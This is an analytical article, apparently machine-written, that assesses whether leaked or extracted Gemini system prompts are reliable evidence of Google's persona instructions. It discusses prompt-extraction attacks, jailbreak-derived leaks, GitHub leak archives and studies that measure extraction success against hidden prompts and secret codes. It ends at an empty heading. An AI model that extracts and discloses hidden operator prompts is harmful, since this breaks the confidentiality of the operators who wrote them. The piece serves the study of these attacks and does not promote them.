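# Leaked and extracted Gemini system prompts as evidence of persona instructions

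## System prompts, and how Gemini's have become public

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, and also the name of the chat assistant that runs on them. Google places instructions for the model, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's messages and hidden from the user. Some of these instructions cover practical matters, such as how to format an answer. Others are persona instructions, which give the assistant's name and identity, describe its tone and personality, or specify what it may claim about itself.

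Google does not publish the Gemini app's system prompt. Outsiders know it mainly through extraction, which means getting a model to output its own system prompt, and occasionally through other routes. People often cite the resulting texts as proof of what Google told Gemini to be. Only some of the texts are reliable enough for that, and identifying them requires knowing a little about how system prompts work and how copies can become inaccurate.

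### Where the system prompt sits

A language model reads one continuous sequence of text and adds to it a small piece at a time. In a chat product, the sequence starts with the system prompt, followed by the user's first message, the model's reply, and each later message in turn, with hidden markers separating the parts. The model reads the whole sequence, including the system prompt, whenever it writes. Extraction works because a model can repeat the text it reads.

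Google's developer documentation calls system prompts "system instructions". According to Google's *Set system instructions*, a guide for app makers who use the small Gemini model that runs on phones, these instructions can give the model a persona, set its tone or impose rules, and the model gives them higher priority than the user's prompt. One sample persona is a helpful maths tutor. Google advises keeping the instructions under 150 words because they use up the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

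Developers reach the larger Gemini models through a programming interface (API) and can supply their own system prompt or leave it out. The model's default behaviour is how it answers without a developer's system prompt, though hidden input from the provider may still affect those answers. *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a collection of blog entries by the developer Simon Willison, describes his finding in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 knew the current date when he called it through the API, both with and without a system prompt of his own. OpenAI was evidently giving the model input that he could not see or replace. Google could do the same with Gemini, and an outsider would have a hard time ruling it out.

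### Prompt, training or filter

An assistant's manner can come from post-training as well as from its system prompt. Post-training follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. The company shows the model example answers, has people or other programs rate its attempts, and uses the results to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. None of this appears in the context window, so a model that has learned to be cheerful in post-training is cheerful without an instruction to be.

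Companies also run filters, separate programs that check a draft answer before the user sees it. Google uses both training and filters. AI Agent Index's *Gemini*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents, lists safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use that include post-training to recognise high-stakes actions, and monitoring and filtering while the model runs. It also classes the Gemini app as closed source, so nobody outside Google can inspect how its parts fit together.

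A user could see the same reply whether it came from the system prompt, post-training or a filter. In an invented example, a user writes that she has failed her driving test again, and the assistant answers, "Oh, that's a rough one. Want to go through what the examiner marked down?" The system prompt may contain a line asking for warmth and an offer of a next step. Or there may be no such line, and the model answers this way because raters in post-training preferred replies of this kind to a bare list of driving schools. Or the model's first draft may have told her that she plainly needed more practice, and the model tried again after a filter rejected the draft as unkind.

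Finding an instruction to be warm in a warm product's system prompt doesn't prove that the instruction causes the warmth. Testing that would require removing the instruction and checking whether the product becomes less warm. Google's statements about training the persona are a reason to expect that some of the warmth would remain.

### Four ways a prompt becomes public

Most of the texts in the public archives come from asking a model to recite its system prompt. This method can fail in several ways, the worst being that the model invents the whole prompt. A language model's training data includes many system prompts, so it can write a convincing new one on request, with a name, a date, a tone and some safety rules. Readers can't identify a confabulated prompt like this from its text alone.

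An extracted prompt can also preserve the original's meaning without reproducing it word for word. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared one extracted prompt with the text in the product's own code and found that the wording differed but the semantic similarity was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

Some extracted texts are authentic but are not system prompts. In late 2025 a user extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, covering the model's character, its identity and its "functional emotions". Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that it was training material, which the model had absorbed into its weights. Labelling the document as Claude's system prompt would have preserved its wording but misidentified its source, which is the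 central fact in determining where a persona comes from.

A model with web access might also return a prompt it found online instead of its own. In July 2025, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, obtained what looked like its prompt. Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4, and he could see no way to tell whether it had.

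Sometimes a model outputs all or part of its system prompt when nobody has asked for it. Unlike a recitation given on request, this output can't have been invented to satisfy the request, but it usually appears only once. hCaptcha, a company that makes tests for telling humans from bots, reported suspicious output from the Gemini API to Google, apparently worried that it might be another customer's prompt. Google could not reproduce the fault and eventually concluded that the output might be a hallucination. hCaptcha thought this was possible, but noted that Google could probably have settled the question from its logs, while an outsider could not reach full confidence either way. Someone who sees a stray Gemini prompt in a screenshot can't be sure whether it is real either.

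Code is better evidence of a prompt's exact wording. If a company ships a prompt inside an app or a program, anyone who reads the files gets the text that the developers typed, not a model's paraphrase. Waymo's in-car assistant is an example involving Gemini. But the text in the files may not be the prompt that the product uses. It might be an abandoned draft, a template with blanks that a server fills in later, or one of several layers. Parts of a prompt can also be added after the opening instructions. Willison found that the feature that keeps OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI working towards a goal depends mainly on two prompt files that the program inserts at the end of a turn, so someone who had only the opening instructions would miss them.

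Finally, the company may publish the prompt, as Google does for its command-line coding tool Gemini CLI. Publication confirms who wrote the text, but not whether it is complete and current. Anthropic's published prompts for its Claude apps omit the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use, a gap that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes, citing Willison. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, which xAI blamed on prompt text that included the phrase "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked through the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the phrase. xAI updated its public copies by hand, and at least once the public copy differed from the running prompt.

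### The two archives

Most discussion of leaked Gemini prompts leads back to one of two collections on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The account elder-plinius created CL4R1T4S on 4 March 2025, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Its stated aim is system prompt transparency for all, and its labels include "leak" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). By May 2026 it had about 26,000 stars, GitHub's measure of approval, and a single contributor, according to beam's *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S*. That person may be skilled and careful, but a text's presence in the archive doesn't show that anyone else has checked it.

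The other collection, system_prompts_leaks, is mainly maintained by asgeirtj but works more like a community project, with 21 contributors in the same month by the count in beam's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*. In October 2026 its Google holdings included prompts for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the coding product Antigravity, according to Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks*. The project invites new prompts, updated versions of old ones, variants for different modes and personalities, and details such as the extraction date and model version, according to its guide, *Contributing to the Collection*. Without dates, no one can tell whether two copies differ because one is inaccurate or because the prompt changed between extractions.

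system_prompts_leaks' *Frequently Asked Questions* answers the question of accuracy with "Mostly yes, but with caveats". (The FAQ is unsigned and may be partly machine-written, so it is safer not to attribute it to the maintainer.) It gives two reasons for confidence. The first is that independent extractions often match, which is a good reason, though a limited one. The second is that companies rarely comment on the texts, which is a poor reason because a company that never comments won't deny fakes either.

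Extraction may cut off the end of a very long prompt, and it may not reveal processing on the company's servers or separate safety filters. A company might also detect the attempt and return an altered text. The collection consists mainly of prompts from web and app interfaces, so readers can learn about the consumer version of Gemini from it, but little about what developers encounter through the API.

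Searches for these archives also turn up machine-generated summaries, which are best avoided as evidence. GitHub Trending AI's *AI's Secret Whispers* directs readers to a file in a folder named "chatgpt", while the archive's FAQ describes folders named after companies, such as OpenAI. *system_prompts_leaks Review* (2026) credits the archive with more than 134,000 stars by the end of March 2026; beam's figure for May was about 40,000. Even on the Context Awesome page, which is useful for checking the archive's current contents, headings from inside the prompts appear as subject categories, including "Top U.S. Insurance Companies". Such summaries could also garble persona instructions, and readers could detect the errors only by checking the files in the archive.

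### What Google discloses

Google publishes very little about the Gemini app's system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded "No transparency on system prompts for frontier systems" against Google DeepMind, and gave OpenAI, Meta and three Chinese developers the same entry. It listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing theirs. Willison agreed about Google but not xAI, writing in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products.

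OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long description of how they want their models to behave, so outsiders can compare an extracted prompt with the company's stated aims. As of mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no detailed specification of this kind for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

European rules have produced some disclosure of system prompts, but only to officials. Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose chapter on safety and security asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to the European Commission's AI Office and is not public.

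Google's bug bounty rules suggest that the company did not regard the exposure of a persona as a security problem in itself. The programme pays outside researchers who report flaws. When Google (2023) set out which AI flaws would qualify, it included extraction of the "initial prompt used to prime the model", but only if the extracted text contained sensitive information. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* repeated the condition. A password in a system prompt would presumably have met it, but a paragraph telling Gemini to be warm and witty is unlikely to have done so.

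In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a new programme with rewards of up to $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists theft of sensitive data among the flaws that qualify, and jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues among those excluded. (A jailbreak gets a model to break its rules, and a prompt injection gives it instructions from someone with no right to give them.) The top reward for theft of sensitive data from the main products is $15,000, according to SecurityWeek. An extracted persona paragraph probably still earns nothing, though that is an inference from the new scope and not a rule Google has stated.

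This also makes the texts harder to authenticate. A report that qualified for a bounty would get a reply from Google's engineers, which might indicate whether the text was real, but a report outside the rules gets no such check. Google's public replies haven't provided one either. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer reported that Gemini Pro could leak its system instructions even when those instructions forbade it. A Google spokesperson responded to SC Media by describing testing, training and safeguards against attack, but didn't say what any particular prompt contains.

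### Five questions for each text

Without confirmation from Google, the case that a given text is authentic has to rest on other evidence. The answers to five questions provide most of that evidence, and the same questions apply to all the later cases. OpenAI's hidden GPT-5 prompt is a useful example because Willison worked through much of this reasoning in public.

1. Where did the text come from? The route determines which errors to look for. A recitation might be an invention; a file from an app is probably exact but might be out of use. A text with no account of its origin starts at the bottom.

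2. Do independent copies agree? Independence is the hard part, because archives and forum posts copy from one another. The GPT-5 text came from another user, and Willison could not reproduce it, but he found that a similar one had leaked earlier from ChatGPT, and this inclined him to believe it. One worry remains in such cases: once a leaked prompt is on the web, a later model may have learned it there.

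3. Is the wording exact? For some purposes the gist is enough. For a persona it often isn't, because "you may joke" and "you should joke" are close in meaning and would make different assistants. If only the sense of a text is secure, it can show that Google gave an instruction about humour, and it can't support an argument about the verb.

4. Does the text contain details that a model could not guess? A line stating that Gemini is a helpful assistant from Google is worth next to nothing, since any model would write it. The GPT-5 text set something named "oververbosity" to 3 and something named "Juice" to 64. Better still is a line from the instructions that OpenAI wrote for GPT-5.5 in Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". No model inventing a typical system prompt would come up with the pigeons.

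5. Does the product behave accordingly? When Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, it put the setting at about 3 out of 10, as the leaked text did. A match on an odd detail like this is worth a good deal. A match on something ordinary, such as a friendly tone, is worth much less, because post-training could have produced the friendliness with no prompt at all. A mismatch is awkward to read too: the text may be false, or the model may simply have failed to follow a real instruction.

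## Gemini CLI: extraction checked against a prompt that Google publishes

Gemini CLI is Google's coding assistant for the command line. Google publishes its source code, including the system prompt, under an open licence, so researchers can check extractions against the ground truth, meaning the real text of the prompt. If extraction works badly here, there is little reason to trust it on the Gemini app. Success would be encouraging, though the app is a harder case because nobody outside Google can compare an extraction with the real prompt.

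### The tone rules

When Google released Gemini CLI in June 2025, Willison found its prompt in a single source file and posted a readable copy, *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, under his account name, simonw. The prompt archive elifuzz has a text with an identical opening. That text was almost certainly copied from the code, because it still contains the blanks that the program fills with tool names, and a prompt recited by the model would contain the names instead. The text looks sound, but the archive's date for it, 3 July 2024, is wrong because the tool came out almost a year later.

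The prompt contains little persona. The opening describes the model as "an interactive CLI agent specializing in software engineering tasks" and gives it no name. Under a heading on tone and style, Google asks for a "professional, direct, and concise tone". Replies should have fewer than three lines of text, not counting code, "whenever practical". A rule headed "No Chitchat" bans conversational filler, including openings such as "Okay, I will now..." and endings such as "I have finished the changes...". If the model can't or won't do something, it should say so in a sentence or two without justifying itself at length. However, clarity comes before brevity when a request is ambiguous or an explanation is essential.

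Google probably wrote out "Okay, I will now..." because its models tended to start that way. If so, post-training produced a chatty assistant, and the prompt restrains it for people who want to get on with their code. This is an inference, but other companies seem to have had the same problem. In *The DNA of Coding Agents*, Vaughan (2026) found rules against wordy answers in the prompts of OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and concluded that models are too verbose for coding work by default.

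According to Google's *System Prompt Override (GEMINI_SYSTEM_MD)*, users can also export the built-in prompt to a file, read it, and replace all of it with another text. Google advises keeping safety and tool rules in that file and putting any persona in a separate file, GEMINI.md, which users can change from task to task. In this product, at least, Google treats the persona as something for users to adjust.

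### What changed after launch

By April 2026 the prompt named the agent, and Vaughan quotes the new opening as "You are Gemini CLI, an interactive CLI agent specializing in software engineering tasks." The prompt still had the three-line limit and the ban on filler. Vaughan gives the limit as "Under 3 lines of text output per response", without "aim for" or "whenever practical", which makes it a cap instead of a target. Vaughan may have shortened the wording, or Google may have changed it. Anyone who needs to know which version applies can export the prompt from the release they are using.

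Gemini CLI now assembles its prompt from pieces when it starts, so there is no longer one fixed text to compare an extraction with. The assembled prompt is roughly 20,000 to 24,000 characters long. A fair comparison needs the prompt from the same version with the same settings. Otherwise, Google's edits would be counted as extraction errors.

The tool also has a smaller audience now, because in June 2026 Google moved unpaid users and Google One subscribers to Antigravity CLI. Google's *Preview release* (2026) shows that development of Gemini CLI continued into October, but warns that Google has not optimised it for Gemini 4 Argon.

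### How close the extractions came

*Just Ask*, a January 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues (revised in June), used an AI agent that questions another model, tracks which approaches work and tries again. They ran it on Gemini CLI and measured its accuracy by comparing the extracted prompt with the one in Google's published source. In a separate experiment, they wrote their own system prompts for Gemini 3 Pro and tried to extract them under three levels of protection.

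| Target | Condition | Similarity to the real prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The study's own methods | 0.872 |
| Gemini CLI | With requests from an older collection added | 0.919 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Planted prompt, no defence | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Planted prompt with an order not to reveal it | 0.652 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Planted prompt with a description of known extraction methods | 0.578 |

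The older collection, Raccoon, scored 0.919 on Gemini CLI when used alone, so the improvement in the second row did not come from the new agent. Gemini CLI was also an unusually easy target. The same agent scored only 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose source is public too.

The Gemini CLI score may also be atypical because Google's prompt had been on the web since June 2025, so a later Gemini model might have learned parts of it in training. That is less likely with the app's prompt, which has no official public copy. Publishing the prompt makes extraction easier to check, but it may also make extraction look more accurate than it is.

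The planted prompts avoid this problem, but the differences between the rows are less reliable than they look. A plain order not to reveal the prompt lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.05, but the same order slightly raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.600 to 0.616, which suggests a fair amount of noise. In another of the study's experiments, with three runs per model, the standard deviation for the full agent was 0.05 or more on five of six models. The drop to 0.578 under the stronger defence is more likely to be real, since the scores of all four models in the experiment fell by a similar amount.

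For some comparisons, Zheng and colleagues report the best of several attempts. In one test with a planted prompt, the best of three attempts on a Gemini Flash model scored 0.812. They could identify the best attempt because they had the true prompt to compare it with. Someone extracting the Gemini app's prompt has to guess which attempt is best, and will sometimes guess wrong.

### What the score measures

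Semantic similarity sounds like a judgement about meaning, but it is a calculation. A separate OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers arranged so that texts with related content get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the product of their lengths. With only two numbers per text, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and two lists pointing in exactly the same direction would score 1. A score of 0.872 therefore doesn't mean that the extraction recovered 87% of the words or rules.

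The Gemini CLI extraction's score is hard to interpret without knowing how high two loosely related prompts would score. In the paper's worked example, an unnamed model describes itself twice. One answer mentions being helpful, harmless and honest and declining harmful requests; the other mentions helpfulness, safety and truthfulness and refusing to assist with illegal activities. Almost any assistant could have produced either answer, yet they score 0.891 against each other, higher than the Gemini CLI extraction scored against Google's source.

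Persona instructions are especially exposed to this weakness. Suppose a real prompt contained the first of these lines and an extraction returned the second:

- "You are warm and witty, and you may say that you have feelings."
- "You are warm and witty, and you may not say that you have feelings."

The subject, the order and nearly all the words are the same, so an embedding model would probably place the two lines close together. But only the first line lets the assistant tell a lonely user that it has missed them. Anyone using the extraction as evidence of what Google lets Gemini claim about itself would reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

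In a full prompt the error would be even harder to see. The launch version of the Gemini CLI prompt has seven bullet points on tone, among pages about files, tests and shell commands. An extraction could garble all seven and still get a high score because of the rest. Zheng and colleagues score the whole prompt and don't score the tone rules separately, so their result supports the claim that extraction recovers most of what the Gemini CLI prompt is about, but doesn't show that it would preserve the words "whenever practical".

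They also extracted texts from 41 commercial models, mostly without a known prompt for comparison, and sorted the results by quality. Only one text (2%), from xAI's Grok, was classed as verbatim. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules. The remaining 68% were weak paraphrases that gave a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm, which is roughly what a person could write without access to the model.

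### Agreement is not accuracy

Without a source file to check against, Zheng and colleagues judge an extraction by how closely a model's answers agree. They get several answers from the model, some by repeating one method and some by switching methods, and average the similarity scores between them. An average of 0.7 or more counts as a successful extraction. By this standard they succeeded with all 41 models. The success rate would have been 73% with a threshold of 0.8 and 46% with 0.85. Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 0.850.

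The reasoning is sensible as far as it goes. A model that makes up a prompt ought to make up a different one each time, whereas a model that reads from a real prompt should keep returning to the same text. And where the researchers knew the real prompt, agreement and accuracy did go together, with a correlation of 0.94. (The similarity of 0.94 in their Claude comparison is a separate result.)

A correlation shows that two quantities rise and fall together, not that they are equal. Extractions could agree with one another at 0.85 and match the real prompt at only 0.70, and the correlation would be perfect if that gap stayed constant. The researchers also calculated the correlation over conversations of several turns, in which the model reveals more over time. Both scores might rise simply because the answers get longer and fuller.

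A more serious problem is that every test behind the correlation included a real prompt. Even without a system prompt, a Gemini model reached through the API has been taught in post-training that it is a helpful assistant from Google that avoids harm and tries to be accurate. If asked about its instructions five times, it might well give that description each time. The answers would agree closely even though there was no prompt to extract.

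This could easily have happened in the study. The researchers reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Of the 41, 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with no hidden instructions. Some providers may have added a system prompt, but the researchers had no way to see whether they had. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. It would be odd for a provider to put that in a prompt, so training is the easier explanation.

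Zheng and colleagues report no control that puts the same questions to a model with no system prompt to see whether agreement falls. The planted prompts can't replace that control, because the researchers built them from the models' own earlier self-descriptions. A model that ignored its planted prompt and described itself as usual could still have scored well. This may account for some of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.702 and some of the 0.578 that remained under the strongest defence. A better test would plant a persona that the model would never give itself, such as a gloomy lighthouse keeper who dislikes questions, and measure how much of it the extraction recovered.

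The paper acknowledges part of the problem. It says that, for models without a public prompt, its score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy", and that accuracy was checked only where the real text was known. This is hard to reconcile with its claim of complete success on 41 models.

Agreement between extractions is stronger evidence that they are accurate when they come from the Gemini app rather than the API, because Google gives the app a system prompt to extract. Even for the app, agreement on an odd formatting rule is stronger evidence than agreement that Gemini is friendly and helpful.

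### An earlier test for invented prompts

Checking extractions against one another predates *Just Ask*. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) planted prompts in 11 models and measured success by the words recovered. Their strict measure requires every sentence of the prompt to appear unchanged in the extraction. Their looser measure requires at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order.

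One of their three test sets, 153 prompts that give a model a role such as a food critic, is close to persona instructions. Depending on the model, between 77% and 98% of these prompts counted as recovered on the looser measure, and between 14% and 85% on the strict one. Even GPT-4, which did well on both, went from 94% to 68%. Many extractions that look complete therefore have a changed sentence somewhere. The strict measure would catch the extra "not" in the example about feelings, but the looser one would miss it because every word of the original is still there and in order.

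To tell real prompts from invented ones, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model on 16,000 extractions. It compares one extraction with others from the same target and estimates how much of the real prompt that extraction contains. When it was highly confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for five of the six models they show, and about 80% of the time for the weakest. That is better than judging by eye. But every target in the tests had a real prompt, so the second model learned to separate good extractions from bad ones, and its accuracy on a target with no prompt is unknown.

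Zhang and colleagues also tried extracting prompts from commercial chatbots. Their extractions of Claude 3's prompt came close to a version Anthropic had published, except that three sentences were consistently missing and one was new. The missing sentences dealt with controversial topics, stereotyping and helping to express views that Claude disagrees with, which are among the parts most relevant to its character. The researchers thought that Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the nine days between the published version and their extraction. They may be right, since the extractions agreed with each other, but the extractions would also agree if Claude left out the same sentences every time.

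Three researchers extracted a consistent prompt from Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, and had nothing to compare it with. Two of them worked at Google DeepMind, but their paper doesn't confirm the text.

### A code that no model could guess

Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) took a different approach in their Nevan study, published as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with an order never to reveal it, and had a human-directed AI agent try to extract it. Success required the exact code. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so a model that produces the right one must have copied it from the system prompt rather than invented a plausible prompt or described itself from training.

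The agent obtained the code from 296 of 363 models, including 23 of the 28 Google models in the list. It succeeded with 15 of the 20 Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and every Gemini 2.5 model listed. It failed with two previews of Gemini 3.1 Pro and with Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

This is stronger evidence than a similarity score that Gemini models can copy hidden text exactly, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested only one short string, not a whole prompt. A model might copy a code exactly because it looks like something that must not change, and still paraphrase the paragraph about tone beside it. They also caution that a model that did not reveal the code resisted only the methods they tried, and that other methods might work.

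The newer Flash models' resistance to extraction is only weak evidence against leaked prompts attributed to them, such as the Gemini 3.8 Flash text in the larger GitHub archive. The models in the study had strict orders to guard a secret, and Google may give the app's model no such order about its persona.

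## Texts wrongly or doubtfully presented as Gemini's system prompt

Gemini models can copy hidden text exactly, but a text labeled "Gemini system prompt" was not necessarily ever hidden. Some look invented, at least one comes from a public help page, and others may belong to the software a person was using to reach the model.

### The April 2024 rules on opinions and self-awareness

On 9 April 2024 Google dropped the waiting list for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the API and added support for system prompts (Willison, 2024, *Three major LLM releases in 24 hours (plus weeknotes)*). A text presented as Gemini's own system prompt is dated two days later, 11 April. The archive that holds it misdated the Gemini CLI prompt by almost a year, but the date is believable because kennethleungty (2024) posted a very similar text on GitHub on 12 April.

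Both copies introduce Gemini as "a large language model created by Google AI" and then list rules, most of them persona instructions. Gemini must not give personal opinions, promote itself, express a desire for self-preservation, or claim to be a person or to have self-awareness or consciousness. If Google wrote the text, it would be good evidence that the company used the prompt to control what Gemini says about its inner life.

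The 11 April copy has twelve rules. Nine are word for word the same in the 12 April copy, and a tenth differs by one word. The other two are a rule on opinions, which ends "Remain objective and unbiased in your responses", and a rule against emotional responses, which ends "Keep your tone neutral and factual". The 12 April copy has no rule on emotions, and its rule on opinions ends "Keep your tone neutral and objective and unbiased in your responses", which looks like the two earlier endings run together. A model reciting a longer text or a person retyping one could make this mistake.

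The two copies are not usefully independent. Both have the same markers around the answer, and the 11 April copy includes the conversation, which shows that the markers came from a jailbreak the user had sent earlier. kennethleungty probably used the same jailbreak or copied from someone who had. The line introducing the rules differs between the copies, which suggests two separate runs rather than copying, but two runs of the same jailbreak would show only that the model answered consistently.

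The only checkable detail in the text is a knowledge cutoff of November 2023. Anyone could compare this with Google's documentation for the model, or with what the model knew about events before and after that month. A match would be some evidence that the text is genuine, because models don't reliably know their own cutoff. Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* recommends adding the cutoff date to Gemini 3 Flash's system prompt so that the model knows it. But a model can also make a reasonable guess from how little it knows about recent months.

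The cutoff is also hard to reconcile with another text from the Gemini 1.5 period. Dejan's *Gemini System Prompt* reproduces instructions for Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the app, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They state that the assistant has no cutoff date because it can use search results, and they list things it can't do, such as set timers or control lights. The April text doesn't mention search, tools or formatting, so it probably didn't come from that product. If it came through the API, Google would not normally have supplied a system prompt.

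Dejan also gives a prompt for an experimental model called Gemini 1.5 8B, with instructions to "Respond in the persona of Gemini", to be helpful, informative and friendly, to avoid harm, and to be creative when appropriate. A model could have guessed everything in this text. The persona instruction is also odd, since "You are Gemini" already appears in the sentence before it. By contrast, the Gemini Nano text on the same page has blanks for a web page's address, title and contents, so it probably came from a program's files.

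The 8B text and the April text open with the same sentence but differ after that. Google may have reused the opening, but a stock self-description learned in post-training would also explain the match.

The 8B text is almost certainly confabulated. The April text is harder to classify, but the best guess is that the model turned its trained habits into a list of rules. If so, the text might still reflect post-training, which may well have discouraged Gemini from claiming feelings. The wording would not be Google's, though, and it would be wrong to quote it as Google's instruction.

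### A Gemini model that recited Meta's prompt

An anonymous web page of 19 December 2024, *gemini 2.0 flash exp*, gives the "system prompts" of two experimental Gemini models and shows how much a model's answer can differ from anything Google wrote. One prompt is a list of nearly forty rules, including never to pretend to be human and never to mention being an AI language model. A company could in principle want both rules, but an assistant that followed both would behave strangely.

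The other answer, from a model labelled "gemini 1206", begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant." It continues with two short paragraphs about avoiding harmful content and false information. Meta published this text in 2023 as the default prompt for Llama 2, its family of language models. Developers copied it into many web pages and programs, so a Gemini model could easily have memorised it in training. The page doesn't say where the user ran the models, so a third-party service might instead have inserted the prompt. Either explanation is more likely than Google using Meta's prompt for Gemini.

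Assuming no outside service inserted it, this confabulated prompt is exact, although people tend to expect such prompts to be vague and to change with each attempt. Another user who got the same answer would find a perfect match on the web and might take it as confirmation.

### A developer template that became a leak

The text beginning "You are a very strong reasoner and planner" is a template near the end of Google's guide for developers, but it circulates as the system prompt of Gemini 3. According to the guide, researchers found that the template improves results on benchmarks where an agent must follow a complex rulebook while dealing with a user. Google invites developers to adapt it.

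The template has nine numbered rules about planning, weighing risks, finding the causes of problems and checking facts. It doesn't name Gemini or Google. Its only persona content is the opening sentence and an instruction to keep going despite the time taken or the user's frustration.

At least one person described the prompt correctly from the start. On 25 November 2025 Transformer-周 (2025), an AI blogger on the Chinese site Weibo, presented it as an official prompt for improving Gemini 3's work as an agent. The blogger added that they had not seen a provider's API documentation include sample system prompts before. Nineteen days later Datawhale's *Gemini 3.0 系统提示词泄露了!* (2025) said in its headline that Gemini 3.0's system prompt had leaked. It reported that the prompt had appeared on Twitter, and printed the nine rules in Chinese and English.

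Other undated pages show intermediate versions of the mistake. Mo 动态's *DeepMind发布“Gemini 3 Pro系统指令”* correctly credits Google DeepMind with publishing the text, but presents it as Gemini 3 Pro's system instructions. Data Party THU's *Unlock Gemini 3.0* calls it Gemini 3.0's "publicly released system prompt", which the model must follow before it acts. It also counts ten principles, apparently because it numbers an excerpt from the template as the tenth.

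The confusion probably starts with Google's terminology. "System instructions for Gemini 3" can mean instructions that a developer may give to Gemini 3, or instructions that Google has given it. A reader who takes the second meaning may easily mistake the text for a leak, particularly in a screenshot that leaves out the rest of the page.

The mistake matters because people draw conclusions from the text. Voila Labs analyses it paragraph by paragraph as the system prompt of Google's models and finds an "Agentic Persona" in the opening lines. This analysis may be a fair account of what the template does in a developer's product, but it is not evidence of the persona Google gives Gemini in the app. Google might use the same rules in one of its own products, but none of these pages reports extracting them from one.

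A second template in Google's guide could cause more confusion. It begins "You are Gemini 3, a specialized assistant for", followed by a blank for the field, and calls the model "precise, analytical, and persistent". Suppose a company selling a data science tool fills in the blank, and a user later extracts the tool's prompt perfectly. The text would be a genuine system prompt that names Gemini and contains some of Google's own wording, but it would belong to the company. Unusual details are good evidence that a prompt wasn't invented, but here they would show only that the company had used Google's template.

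### Does a repeated answer have to be real?

In *System instruction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted a long text from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and asked whether Gemini had made it up. The text opens with "You are Gemini, a large language model built by Google" and gives rules for using Search, Maps and YouTube, with pieces of code. Another user replied that Gemini was hallucinating and that the real prompts were available on the web. The first user disagreed, arguing that Gemini was very unlikely to invent exactly the same answer several times. The prompts on the web also needed checking.

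If a model gives the same system prompt word for word each time it is asked, that is some evidence that it didn't make the prompt up. Suppose a made-up prompt is 200 tokens long and the model has a 90% chance of choosing the token that continues it at each step. The chance of producing that exact text is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, so the model would almost never repeat it. But if the chance at each step is 99.9%, the chance of producing the whole text is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, and the model would usually repeat even a made-up prompt.

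A model may repeat a text exactly because it is copying a system prompt, copying its own earlier answer in the same conversation, or reciting something it memorised, such as Meta's prompt. At a temperature of 0, according to Google's guide, the model always picks the most probable token, so it can also repeat an invention indefinitely. Exact repetition is therefore good evidence against free invention under ordinary settings, but weak evidence that the text is Gemini's current system prompt. The user didn't say whether the repeated answers came from separate conversations.

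The user also noticed that Gemini sometimes deleted the answer soon after showing it. That suggests a filter reacted to the text, but a filter for system prompts would presumably also react to a convincing fake.

Better evidence comes from the text itself. One instruction tells the model what to do "After using Google Maps and Google Maps", which makes no sense. Most likely, the original named two different functions of the Maps tool and a later step replaced both names with the product's name. A model inventing a prompt would be unlikely to produce this kind of error.

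Later in the thread, a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported getting a similar text unprompted, perhaps after a tool failed. Both texts include the peculiar advice to use Google as well as YouTube for questions about videos, with the same example of popular cooking videos. The main difference is that the later text has "google" in place of "Google Search". A shared tool description is the simpler explanation for the match, though Gemini 2.5 Pro could have learned the passage from the web.

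The tool rules are probably real, but the first user also posted a long explanation of the tools, generated by Gemini, which mentions "likely" limits on their use and states that Gemini can't see them. That part is guesswork, though a reader could easily quote it as more of the prompt. There is little persona material in any case, mostly the name, the maker and an instruction to act without asking questions first.

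### The image assistant's prompt

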